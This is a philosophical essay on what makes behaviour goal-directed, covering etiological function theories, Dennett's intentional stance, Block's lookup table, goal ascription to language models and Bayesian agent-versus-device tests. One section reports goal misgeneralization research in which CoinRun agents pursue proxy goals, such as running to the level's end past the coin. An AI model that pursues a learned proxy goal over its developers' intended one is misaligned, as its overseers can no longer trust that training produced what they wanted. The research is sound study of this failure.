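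Natural selection, learning and design can each make the "because" in Wright's formula true. A migratory bird sets off at the first autumn chill because ancestors that did so survived the winter more often. A rat presses a lever because earlier presses brought food. A torpedo turns towards a ship because engineers chose a mechanism that would make it hit ships. On Wright's formula, the migration that Perry called automatic can have a purpose, even though the bird has learned nothing. The thermostat's "on" signal can have one too, because a manufacturer wired it that way to warm rooms.

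Wright did not want to build the past into his formula, but Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, thought he had to. She replaced the second clause with the condition that B occurs because past instances of B tended to bring about G. She objected that Wright's version did not explain how a truth about the present case could cause something else in the present. Koons replies that the tendency of certain acts to have a certain result is a general fact, not a present event, and that general facts can help to explain what happens. That may be so, but it doesn't explain how such a fact affects this particular rat. In the cases we understand, it does so through the rat's earlier turns, its ancestors or an engineer who knew the fact.

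The formula also covers some things that hardly anyone would call purposive. Ice in a crack in a rock can hold the crack open, and the ice is there partly because the crack has stayed open. Fast water in a channel stops silt from settling, which keeps the water fast. Woodfield therefore wanted to add that the outcome must be good for the system. Koons supports him with an example from Alvin Plantinga. A murderous regime spreads a gene for poor and painful eyesight through a minority by killing its members who lack the gene. The gene is now common because it damages eyesight, but it would be odd to call damaging eyesight its function.

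Koons prefers to require that a system's functions mostly support one another and that the system exist partly because of that support. This condition does not treat goodness as basic. A heart and lungs meet it, as do the motor, rudder and sensor of a torpedo, but the ice has no comparable set of functions.

### What makes something a mistake

A system's history gives us a standard for judging whether its behaviour has gone wrong. If its goal were simply wherever its behaviour ended up, it could never go wrong. Bedau gives the example of a thermostat with stuck contacts. The contacts are there because opening and closing them keeps rooms at the temperature on the dial, so the thermostat is faulty.

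On its own, however, this standard can be too permissive. Koons objects that on Millikan's account a trait never loses its function, so the sightless eyes of cave fish are still for seeing.

Blood clotting shows how a mistake can arise in a system that normally works well. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mistakes in action* that the platelets that start a clot cannot detect an injury. They react to a short, repeated sequence of three amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury exposes to the blood. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, meaning a physical sign of something that requires action. A fatty deposit in an artery can expose the same sequence when there is no injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery. Similarly, some birds feed a parasite's chick because its song resembles that of their own young.

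An animal often has to rely on markers because the outcome that matters comes too late to guide its behaviour. Nutrients from food can take several hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that kept eating until they arrived would eat far too much. Animals stop eating partly because their stomachs have stretched.

We could not identify these mistakes from chemistry alone. A very different sequence of amino acids might start clots just as reliably, while a slightly different one might start them when there is no injury. Hill and colleagues argue that a response is correct if it lets the organism act effectively in its surroundings, and mistaken otherwise. They use history mainly to explain how markers become established. Natural selection establishes some over generations, and an animal can learn others during its life, as when a sound that regularly comes before food becomes a marker for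 food.

This weakens the claim that only history can supply a standard of correctness. Hill and colleagues separate what a part contributes to a system now from why it evolved. But they start from goals that are hard to dispute, such as not bleeding to death. It is less obvious what would count as effective action for a machine with no survival to protect, unless we ask what its makers wanted.

### A rat with no past

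Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules rearrange themselves into an exact copy of a trained, hungry rat. (The philosopher Donald Davidson told a similar story in 1987 about a duplicate of himself.) The copy has no ancestors, training or designer. When an experimenter puts it at the entrance of the maze, it runs to the food. If someone made the food unpleasant, the copy would presumably work less for it, as ordinary rats do.

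On Millikan's version of the formula, the copy's first run has no goal, because there are no past instances to explain it. Many people find this hard to believe. "It is going to the food" predicts the copy's movements as well as it predicts the original's, and no observer could tell the two apart.

Someone who holds the historical view can accept the odd result that the copy has no goals at first. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, because it came from the wrong place, and perhaps the copy's behaviour isn't goal-directed for a similar reason. On this view the copy would soon have goals anyway, since after a few meals it would have a history of its own. This position is consistent, but it makes goals much less useful to an observer, because the copy and the original would differ in their goals while behaving identically.

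Another reply is that nothing like this ever happens, and that our concepts need not give sensible answers in impossible situations. Koons does not discuss the copy, but he has a good answer, because his cases do happen. Every useful mutation appears first in one animal. As Koons reads Millikan, the new trait has no function in that animal, however much it helps, because it has not yet contributed to anyone's reproduction. The same goes for the first example of a new gadget, even if it works exactly as its inventor planned. Millikan could say that the gadget gets its function from the inventor's intention, which does have a history, but she could not say this about the mutation, which has no inventor.

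Koons therefore drops history from his definition and makes a system's purposes depend on its present internal organisation, together with general facts about causes and chances. Barandiaran and Rama also reject evolutionary history as the source of biological norms and base them on how a living system maintains itself. On either view, the copy could have goals from the start.

History still seems useful for saying what counts as a fault, but it is less clear why we need it to say what an animal is trying to do now.

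### An agent that ran past the coin

A trained AI system makes a better test case than the swamp rat, because it exists and its developers know how they trained it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Training took 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels.

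The researchers then placed the coin at random in spots the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers intended.

A character that runs right will touch some coins by accident, so the score alone is misleading evidence that an agent seeks coins. Another team later trained an agent in the same way for *CoinRun* (2023), and it got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The team thought the trained agent could plausibly have done better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. They also saw it run past coins without seeking them out.

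"Run right" and "go to the wall" still predicted the same behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The critic, a separate part of the network, estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest near the end of the level, just before the wall, and in a test on 950 images they barely changed when a coin was visible. The critic's estimates were therefore evidence for "go to the wall", even though the agent's movements were evidence for "run right".

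If we go by the agent's history, its goal is the coin. It would have earned no reward in training if the researchers had removed the coin from the levels, but as much as before if they had removed only the wall. The agent runs right because running right used to bring coins, so running past one is a mistake. In the terms of *Mistakes in action*, the right-hand end had become a marker for the coin, and the marker was now misleading.

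If we go by behaviour, the agent's goal is to move right, and it succeeds. This answer is better for predicting what the agent will do in the next level, while the historical answer is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether training has worked. But training gave the agent no reason to respond to the coin instead of the end of the level, so knowing what the reward depended on does not tell us which feature of the game the agent learned to follow.

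Two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues make this clearer:

- They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had rewarded something that was both yellow and a line, so the history does not determine which of the two the agent should now want.
- They rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Historically, the keys were a means to the chests, but the agent now collected them as if they were worth having in themselves.

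Langosco and colleagues also wanted to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that has stopped working. They proposed that misgeneralization occurs when reward is low but the agent's path is more probable, on average, if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following fixed reactions. They tested this on artificial paths through a small grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.0674 for a path that imitated a memorised route, with random wandering away from it. The calculation uses no information about training, but it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

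Changing the training history changes the behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues replicated the original result and also reported that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level. Someone who knows that the coin never moved during training therefore has good reason to suspect that the agent will head for the end of the level even when the coin is elsewhere, whether or not they think that history determines its goal.

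### Changing what an act leads to

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn the "because" in Wright's formula into something an experiment can test. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to make a profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

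Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The same calculation for other values of p and q shows what a mouse that wants cheese should do:

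| p (moves as it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

An experimenter changes p or q, lets the mouse learn about the change over many trials, and then records which way it settles on. If the mouse switches whenever the better choice switches, its choice depends on the consequences. Moving the cheese in a single trial wouldn't test this, because the mouse would have no chance to learn about the change.

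Two further experiments separate means from ends. In the first, the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. In the second, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square each time, so its choice has no effect. If it then stops adjusting to the location of the cheese, its earlier adjustments were for the sake of what its choice led to. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system under several assumptions. One is that every agent finds the best available policy after each change, which real mice do not always do.

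Unlike Millikan's version of Wright's formula, the test does not require past instances of the behaviour. The swamp rat would pass because it would learn a new route if the food moved. But a system's history matters when the system cannot adapt. The thermostat wired to an air conditioner keeps sending the same signal, so by itself it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies stay fixed after training.

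This helps to explain the conflict over CoinRun. The training process and the network together adapt when the coin moves, as the experiment with 2% of levels showed, so on this definition they form an agent whose goal is the coin. The finished network does not adapt, so it is not an agent. This result is uncomfortable because a developer would release the finished network, which runs competently past coins to the end of the level. Anyone who wants to predict what it will do next still needs a way to describe that behaviour.

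A language model agent may be different, because it can adapt without further training. If it reads in a manual that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it can switch to another command during the same task. If it keeps using the command, that could be because it doesn't care about the files or because it didn't understand the change.

The definition also depends on how the experimenter describes the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone has to label by hand which variables are ordinary events and which are the rules that govern them. The ice in the cracked rock is not an agent if the relevant rule is the temperature at which water freezes, because that stays the same whatever the ice does to the crack. But if the rule is how much ice forms there each winter, it might well change once the ice no longer held the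 crack open, and the ice would then count as an agent. The paper adds that the definition only sorts systems into agents and non-agents, so it can't be used to measure how strongly a system pursues its goal.

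## What does Dennett's intentional stance claim?

The finished CoinRun network runs past coins to the end of the level, and "it is trying to get to the right-hand end" predicts this whatever its training rewarded. For the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, having a goal comes down to predictive success of this kind. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. ("Intentional" is a philosophers' term here. It describes states that are about something, such as a belief about the weather, and does not mean "on purpose".)

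### Three predictions of one chess move

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and you leave a knight where its rook can take it. If the rook takes the knight, you will win the rook. Dennett described three strategies, or stances, for predicting what the computer will do.

From the physical stance, you would predict the machine's move by applying the laws of physics to the state of every circuit. This would work in principle, but nobody could do the calculation. People mostly take this stance when something has gone wrong, as in "nothing will happen, because it isn't plugged in".

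From the design stance, you ignore the physics and assume that each part does its job. If you have read the program, you can predict its move by following its instructions yourself. Suppose it checks your reply to each of its moves, and counts a knight as 3 points and a rook as 5. If taking your knight would lose its rook, it would gain 3 points and lose 5, so it will play something else. Your prediction will be right unless the machine breaks down.

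You can take the intentional stance without having read the program. You assume that the computer knows where the pieces are, wants to win and will choose a sensible move. A sensible player would not give up a rook for a knight, so you predict that the computer will not take the knight.

If the program does not consider your reply, it will take the knight, and the prediction from the intentional stance will be wrong. Dennett thought that in such cases we first look for missing information or different goals, and only then doubt the system's rationality. You could repair the prediction by saying that the program wants your pieces but can't see your reply, which would also help you set another trap. But you learn something about the design from each repair, and after enough of them you have given up the assumption of rationality and taken the design stance.

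Dennett believed that even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, makes the same point about AlphaGo, which played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Lee could predict its moves only by asking what a rational opponent would do to win. The intentional stance seldom narrows the prediction to a single move, though. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett estimated that it usually rules out nine in ten legal chess moves, which would leave four out of forty.

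### What a system ought to believe and want

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the strategy in steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what furthers those desires if those beliefs are true.

Roughly, a system ought to believe the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. The desires we attribute to it start with basics such as survival, food and the absence of pain, and extend to whatever it believes is the best means to them. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right, we expect it to go right, even if we know nothing about its training.

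These rules stop an observer from explaining away every failure. If the mouse goes left, we can't just say that it wanted the cat to eat it. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need their own explanation, such as that a clever friend told the person something untrue. An observer who keeps having to invent such explanations is probably using a bad interpretation. Dennett's example is someone who insists that a woman thought the bullets in her gun were foil-wrapped chocolates, and so did not believe it was loaded.

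Speech lets us attribute much more specific desires. Nobody could work out from behaviour alone that a customer wants a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy. But Dennett warned that language also makes desires look more exact than they are. He imagined a customer who asks for baked beans and gets the reply "Yes sir. How many?" The same caution applies to a language model agent, which receives its task and reports on it in words.

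### How this differs from behaviourism

Dennett judged goals by observable behaviour, as the behaviourists did, but he did not try to define them in terms of movements. He argued mainly against B. F. Skinner, an American behaviourist who wanted to predict animals' responses without mentioning what they believe or want.

Dennett imagined a mouse that has learned to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. If an experimenter moves the bar an inch further away, a law connecting the stimulus to those movements would predict that the mouse will poke its nose into empty air, but we expect it to take a fifth step.

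A behaviourist can reply that the mouse has learned to produce an effect, the bar going down, rather than a set of movements. Dennett answered with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. Suppose we train a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures. If he has learned to pick the one that is actually longer, the illusion should not affect him, but we expect him to fall for it. The behaviourist could redefine the stimulus again, as the whole pattern of lines and arrowheads, but it would then be hard to say which patterns belong together without mentioning how long the lines look to him.

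Desires are also hard to define one at a time. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he thinks it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and we need to know something about his beliefs to find out whether he wants to stay dry. Dennett accepted this circularity. On his account, an observer tests the beliefs and desires together, by whether they predict what happens next. This also explains a case that was awkward for Tolman's early view, in which a hungry rat sits still while the experimenter prepares the maze. The rat wants food if that assumption helps us predict what it will do in the maze.

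Dennett agreed with Skinner that beliefs and desires cannot be the foundation of psychology, because explaining behaviour by them takes rationality for granted. He compared this assumption to a loan. A scientist who says that one part of the brain sends another a "message" has borrowed some intelligence, and has to repay it by finding a mechanism that reads the message. Hull tried to avoid borrowing altogether by deriving striving from stimuli and reactions.

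### Why the thermostat counts and the lectern does not

Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough. He made similar remarks about clams, apple trees and lightning. An electrician had told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, which was useful advice for protecting a water pump. Dennett thought it was hopeless to try to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it useful to treat as if they do.

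Dennett credited the thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, then said that even this was too generous, since a thermostat has no concept of heat. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected differently. Its "belief" is about a boiler only because someone has attached it to one. This is consistent with the example of the thermostat wired to an air conditioner by mistake, which sends the same signal as before.

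Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can spot people shivering and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It would also choose the fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. The more the device can do, the harder it is to move it to another job without its behaviour changing in response. In his view, representing the world is a matter of degree, with the simple thermostat near one end and people at the other, and there is no "magic moment" at which such a device begins to do it.

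But on this view, everything might count as having beliefs and desires. Dennett raised the problem himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If the lectern were rational, believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there, we would predict that it would stay put, and it does. Dennett replied that the stance gives us no predictive power here, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the belief and desire to match. The same is true of the idea that Weiss's raindrop wants to reach the sea.

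Much in this reply depends on who is predicting. An engineer can predict a thermostat from its wiring, and perhaps a torpedo too. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians clever enough to predict everything on Wall Street from the motion of its particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, so it seems we would be like the lectern to them.

Dennett answered that the Martians would miss real patterns in human behaviour. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors without seeing that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. He also imagined a human and a Martian competing to predict what happens after a woman answers the phone, says, "You're coming home early?", and asks the caller to pick up some wine. The human, who overhears her, predicts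 that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and would find the human's success baffling. Dennett concluded that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule called the unity condition, under which a goal must explain a set of cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. "It wants food" covers all of these cases, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. A simple thermostat fails the condition because the bending of one metal strip explains every case that "it wants the room to be warmer" would explain. A torpedo with one steering mechanism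 would fail for the same reason. If the aim is to exclude simple machines, this is a better test than whether the observer needs the intentional stance, because Nozick's Martians could apply it and get the same answer as we do.

### Are goals only useful fictions?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, and so is what he called his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. Both are well defined, but only the centre of gravity helps us to describe real forces.

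A computer program prints ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, which produces five black bars. The program then adds random errors. You could send someone an exact copy of the picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits (one per dot), or by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds it.

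Suppose that stating the rule takes 50 bits (an invented figure) and that a proportion p of the dots have the wrong colour. With an efficient code, saying which dots are wrong takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Dots with the wrong colour | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total (full list: 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 73 | 123 |
| 10% | 50 | 422 | 472 |
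| 25% | 50 | 730 | 780 |
| 50% | 50 | 900 | 950 |

When a quarter of the dots are wrong, mentioning the bars still makes the description of the picture shorter. Mentioning them makes it longer once half the dots are wrong, so the pattern is gone, even though the same program printed the picture. Dennett differs sharply from the etiological account here, because he holds that how a picture was made does not give it a pattern.

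This also gives a better reason for excluding the lectern. "It stays where it is" is shorter than a description of what it believes and wants, and predicts just as much.

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life makes the answer to Nozick clearer. Its grid is made of cells that are either on or off, and each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. Anyone can use this rule to predict the next step perfectly. But a computer could in principle be built from these cells, and a computer can play chess. Dennett quoted an estimate of about ten trillion cells for a machine that contains such a computer and can also copy itself.

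Someone who recognised the chess player could predict its next move in their head instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction could be wrong, because the program could play badly or stray cells could damage it. But they would already know all the physics of that world, so they would not be taking the intentional stance out of ignorance.

Dennett called his position mild realism. One sign that a pattern is real is that you could get rich by betting on it. He argued that people could do this by using beliefs and desires to predict behaviour, whereas they have got rich from astrology only by selling its patterns to others.

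The position is harder to accept when two interpretations differ about something serious. Dennett imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well for years, and each treats his failures as noise. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones disagrees. Dennett held that even if Brown turns out to be right, his account of Ella need not be the true one, because there may be no deeper fact that settles which account was correct. One correct prediction doesn't decide between two accounts with long records of success, but it is harder to believe that there was no fact about whether Ella wanted to die. Anyone who uses the stance to judge whether an AI system is safe would face the same problem if two accounts of its goals gave the same predictions about its everyday work but different ones about a rare catastrophe.

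### Block's giant lookup table

If only predictive success matters, then how a system produces its behaviour shouldn't. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that how behaviour is produced does matter. Block was writing about intelligence, but his example can also test claims about goals.

Block describes a machine that would answer sensibly for an hour whatever you typed, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A team of programmers picks out all those in which the second speaker's replies make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After your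 reply, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

Suppose Aunt Bertha would spend the hour trying to persuade you to visit. If you say you are busy on Sunday, the machine suggests Monday, and if you complain about the train fare, it offers to pay. You can predict all this very well by assuming that the machine wants you to visit. Yet the machine only looks up lines, and any wish behind them seems to be one the programmers imagined for Bertha.

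One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimated roughly that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that if an unintelligent machine that responds sensibly is conceivable, even if nobody could build it, then intelligence can't just mean the ability to respond sensibly.

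Block reports that Dennett pressed this objection at a conference in 1978. Dennett proposed instead that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block answered that this concedes his point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside. As a point about definitions, that seems right. Dennett could still say that good behaviour is excellent evidence of what happens inside. In *True Believers* he argued that brains are too small to store a separate response for every situation, so anything of practical size that behaves as flexibly as a person must represent the world more compactly. On that view, we can ignore the lookup table when we interpret actual systems, though it still shows that the behaviour and the goal are not the same thing.

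Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. A question about this morning's news would certainly expose the machine, but Block allows the programmers to imitate someone who has been cut off from the news for years, like Robinson Crusoe. Continuing the conversation until the tape runs out doesn't do much to show a lack of intelligence either, because people can't keep talking forever.

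### Whose goal is it when a language model acts?

A language model cannot be Block's table, because it replies sensibly to conversations that nobody has recorded. But it does learn from what people have written, so one might suspect that its apparent goals are echoes of theirs. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a version of this idea. Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of one), given the tokens so far:

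p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Knowing what a writer wants helps a model predict the next word. The paper argues that models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. A model that continues a homesick sailor's letter may therefore represent the wish to go home without having it. The paper also says that language models are not trained to accomplish any goal beyond predicting words. But developers now also train many models to carry out tasks, so the letter example is a poor guide to what an agent is doing when it runs commands on a computer.

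It is then unclear what the goal belongs to. Suppose a dealer and a customer both use the same model to negotiate over a car. In one conversation it tries to push the price up, and in the other it tries to push it down. "The model wants a high price" predicts its behaviour in only the first conversation, so it is better to ascribe a goal to each running conversation. But if the model refuses to lie about the car's mileage in either conversation, and in thousands of others, we can predict more by ascribing the aim of avoiding such lies to the model.

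An experimenter could test such a claim by stopping a negotiation halfway and letting a different model continue from the same transcript. If the second model keeps working towards the same price, the instructions and the conversation so far are enough to predict the goal. If it starts telling lies that the first model refused to tell, the honesty came from the first model.

Attributing goals to a model is harder when it plays a character. If a user asks it to play a pirate looking for treasure, we predict its next line by asking what the pirate wants. We can predict an actor playing Hamlet by asking what Hamlet wants, but if the theatre catches fire, we need to know what the actor wants. Similarly, a user might break off the pirate story because a child has swallowed bleach. If the model then drops the pirate talk and gives sensible advice, "a helpful assistant playing a pirate" describes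 it better than "a pirate". The assistant might be a character too, but if the model never dropped it under any circumstances, we would have no reason, by Dennett's test, to suppose that there was anything else behind it.

We can use such tests to decide where to ascribe a goal if prediction is enough to justify doing so, but many philosophers doubt that it is. A fictionalist would say that we only pretend that a chatbot wants things, as we do with Hamlet. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, observes that it may be better to trust the outputs of some bots than other people's testimony. A pretence that reliable needs an explanation, and Dennett would say that it follows a real pattern.

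Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend up to a point the idea that language models pass on information without creating any, as photocopiers do. They argue that even new text can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it, but they see a difficulty when a model refers to something new. Suppose an agent finds an unknown fault in a program, calls it "the Tuesday bug" and uses the name consistently from then on. No human writer ever used that name for that fault. The name's reference would be easy to explain if the agent intended it to refer to the fault, and anyone who, like Dennett, judges intentions by how well they explain behaviour can say that the agent did. Dennett's opponents need another explanation, though they could perhaps find one in how people generally use names.

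In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue, partly from research into the models' internal workings, that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. Someone who accepts Block's argument needs evidence of this kind, but it wouldn't be enough to show that a model has a goal, since a model could represent where the treasure is without being disposed to go there.

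Bridewell thinks loose talk about what AI systems want or intend tends to hide how little it explains. When a person intends to go to the bakery, we expect them to remember the decision, find another route if the road is closed and avoid making plans that conflict with it. A program may do one of these things and none of the others. This is a good warning, but Dennett could accept it, because he judges the intentional stance by how well it predicts behaviour. If we say a program "intends to finish the report" and the behaviour we expect never comes, the stance has failed by that standard.

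Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow counts as wanting cheese, and whether a mouse that wants cheese with olives, but not on its own, wants cheese. Dennett could agree that we choose the description and still insist that how well it predicts the mouse's behaviour is an objective fact. But he never said how much better than the alternatives a prediction has to be, and recent formal versions of his stance are attempts to quantify this.

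## How is the intentional stance turned into a measurement?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's test of predictive success into a calculation by comparing two explanations of the same record of behaviour. In the first, the system is a device, which follows a plain rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". In the second, it is an agent, which chooses actions that do well under some utility function. The better an explanation predicts the record, the more probable it becomes.

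### Agent or device?

The observer starts with a set of possible devices. Each device d assigns some probability to the outputs in the record, given the inputs, and has a weight w for how plausible it seemed beforehand. The weights add up to 1, and the device explanation as a whole scores

M_d = Σ w × P(outputs | inputs, d)

The agent explanation's score, M_g, is a similar average over agents with different utility functions. Orseau and colleagues treated the two explanations as equally likely at the start. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence,

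P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

These agents choose a best action with probability 1 − ε and mistakenly choose some other action with probability ε. The observer does not know ε, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. A system that often makes mistakes can therefore still be classified as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tried this out on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where an experimenter could move a yellow triangle along any path. The possible goals were the four balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it (a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons). That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which allows about 280 trillion rules. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of each score, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

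| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

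Raising e to the difference between the two numbers in a row gives the odds that the triangle is an agent. For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940, so the odds are about 940 to 1. The triangle took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it still counted as an agent because the blue balloon is hard to reach without heading for it.

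The path that changed direction was classified as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent explanation that allows the goal to change. Without this, the agent explanation scored 92.14, much worse than the device explanation. The result for the triangle that turned at each wall similarly depends on the list of goals. One could say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but that goal was not on the list.

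The comparison allows only two explanations, so it can favour one even when both are poor. For the random path, it gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, yet guessing each of the 100 moves at random would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either explanation. The observer has to look at the scores themselves to see this.

Choosing the weights fairly is also hard. Orseau and colleagues suggested that an observer would ideally consider every rule a computer could follow, and halve a rule's weight for each extra bit in its program. But a device's program can include a general routine for working out the best action for any goal, so it can imitate any agent with a fixed number of extra bits, however long the record. They proposed counting computing time as well, since planning uses a lot of it. This creates the opposite problem, because planning time isn't counted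 against the agent explanation, and everything may start to look like an agent. They suggested lowering the agents' weights to compensate. There doesn't seem to be a neutral setting, and they accepted that the resulting probability is subjective.

### Does the comparison separate a thermostat from a mouse?

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the mechanical description, "if it is colder than the setting, start heating", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting". They contrasted it with the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short.

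We can check the thermostat with their formulas. Suppose a room is too cold or too warm equally often, and a thermostat always turns the heating on or off correctly. Suppose also that a mouse has cheese on its left or right equally often, and always goes to it. We watch each for ten trials, five of each kind.

A device may respond to each of the two situations with a different unknown probability. Averaged over all values of that probability, the chance of five identical responses in a row is 1/6, so the chance of a device producing both sets of five is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. An agent has a single error rate for all ten trials, and its average chance of making ten correct choices is 1/11. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36), or about 0.77.

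This answer applies to both the mouse and the thermostat, because their records are identical apart from the labels. The probability for the thermostat is also no longer 0.5, because the goal links its two responses, whereas under the device explanation the observer has to learn each one separately. If the observer considers only one device that heats when it is cold and stops when it is warm, with a single unknown error rate, that device also scores 1/11 and the probability returns to 0.5.

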